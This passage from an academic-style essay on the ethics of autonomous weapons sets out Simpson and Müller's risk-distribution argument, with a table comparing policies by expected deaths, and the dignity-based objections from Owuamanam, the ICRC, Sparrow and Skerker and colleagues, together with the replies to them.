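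Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability required of a technology, such as a bridge. Somebody sets a bridge's tolerance level by considering its cost, its usefulness and who would suffer if it fell. If an engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge falls, the engineer is to blame. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is. For a robot, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Public authorities would set the level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robot only under approved conditions. Some civilians might then die without anyone being to blame, unless morality demands perfect reliability.

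One argument for demanding it is that an army protects its own soldiers by sending robots, while the robots' malfunctions kill civilians on the other side, who never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller examine this using policies for a population of 20 million, building on an example by the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
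| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before to benefit the rest. G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but armed robots cannot provide it because they remove all risk to one side's soldiers while the other side's civilians still face some.

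Simpson and Müller argue that using robots is like policy G, and therefore fair, if it meets two conditions. The civilians' risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots must be lower than their risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as technology allows. The standard in the Blog of the APA is too lenient by this test, since a robot that only matched human performance would leave the civilians' risk unchanged.

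The first condition has to hold for each group of civilians, because the average can fall even under a policy like F. If robots reduced expected civilian deaths in a town from 40 to 25 but raised them on the road outside from 5 to 12, the total would fall from 45 to 37. The families on the road would still be worse off and could reasonably object. Simpson and Müller's own principle supports their objection, since it requires a justification that each affected person could accept.

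The comparison also assumes that the war would happen with or without robots. If robots make governments more willing to go to war, some civilians will face risks from wars that would not otherwise have happened. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and do not claim to have answered it. They claim only that their conditions are necessary for using robots justly, not that they are sufficient.

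Within those limits, this defence is probably the best reply to both of Purves and colleagues' arguments, because it requires only that the robot be reliable. People make the moral judgment when they set the tolerance level. Value-sensitive design also has a clear role in this defence, since the authorities could consult the civilians who would bear the risk before deciding how much is acceptable. The defence supports the governor less well, because software that follows every rule can still leave civilians in more danger than a human force would.

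### The argument from dignity

A fair distribution of risk would not satisfy people who object to the way a robot's victims die. Owuamanam made this objection on the ICRC's law and policy blog in August 2026, arguing that the decision to end a human life "requires a conscience". Somebody may authorise the weapon, but nobody considers and chooses the particular death at the moment it happens. The weapon therefore treats a person as a thing to process. On this view, greater accuracy makes no difference, and Owuamanam wants a treaty to prohibit every autonomous weapon designed to target people.

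Part of Owuamanam's case depends instead on whether a weapon's effects can be predicted. Owuamanam compares autonomous weapons with poison and writes that states banned poison because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. That comparison would justify banning unpredictable weapons, but not banning a drone that engineers had tested thoroughly and commanders had confined to a closed road.

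Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, complained in August that states' draft rules did not address weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post published on 3 December, calls for a specific prohibition on these weapons. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also gives legal grounds for a prohibition, including the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers and the risk that police would use such weapons. Machines that were better at recognizing these soldiers could weaken the first of those grounds, but not the argument from dignity.

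The best reply compares autonomous weapons with those that armies already use. A gunner who shells a wood 20 kilometres away never sees the people in it or considers any particular person's death. If the shelling does not violate their dignity, it is hard to explain why an autonomous drone strike would. Skerker and colleagues add that weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the wider group of objections that condemn these weapons for not being human, including the claim that only someone who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice may decide to kill. A civilian has little reason to prefer a human gunner if they would survive the drone's attack but not the gunner's.

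Critics can answer that the drone, unlike the gunner, selects a person rather than a place. Sparrow develops this idea in *Robots and Respect*. Skerker and colleagues explain his view that killing in a just war requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target liable to attack. On this view, a robot that makes its own decision breaks that relationship, and in a sense nobody decides whether the target should die. Skerker and colleagues reply, as Sparrow acknowledges, that a machine could probably break the relationship only if it were a full moral agent, in which case it could itself acknowledge the target.

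Skerker and colleagues then argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked as part of an implicit contract with enemy soldiers, who accept the same danger. The contract covers only agents who can reason morally and understand the value of a life, so a commander cannot pass the permission to kill on to a robot. This explains why being hunted by a machine might wrong a soldier who accepts being shot at by people. But the account assumes that the commander passes the permission on. If the drone is a tool, the commander is using the permission himself, as the gunner does. The account also leaves out civilians, who never gave up their right not to be attacked.

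Simpson and Müller expect the sense of disrespect to fade as robots become common, just as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout machines faded. They point out that nobody now regards artillery as more insulting than face-to-face fighting. The history is plausible, but people can also get used to things that are wrong. For now, the feeling is less uniform than the argument implies. In Verdiesen's studies, the defence staff rated the autonomous drone lower for dignity, but the online civilians did not.

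Consulting people about a design does not answer the argument from dignity, because the machine still selects the victim. Designers could avoid the problem by having a person choose every human target, or by limiting the weapon to objects. But an autonomous weapon that attacks only tanks will still kill the crews inside, so anyone who makes the dignity argument and accepts such a weapon has to explain why a machine may kill soldiers in a tank but not soldiers on foot.
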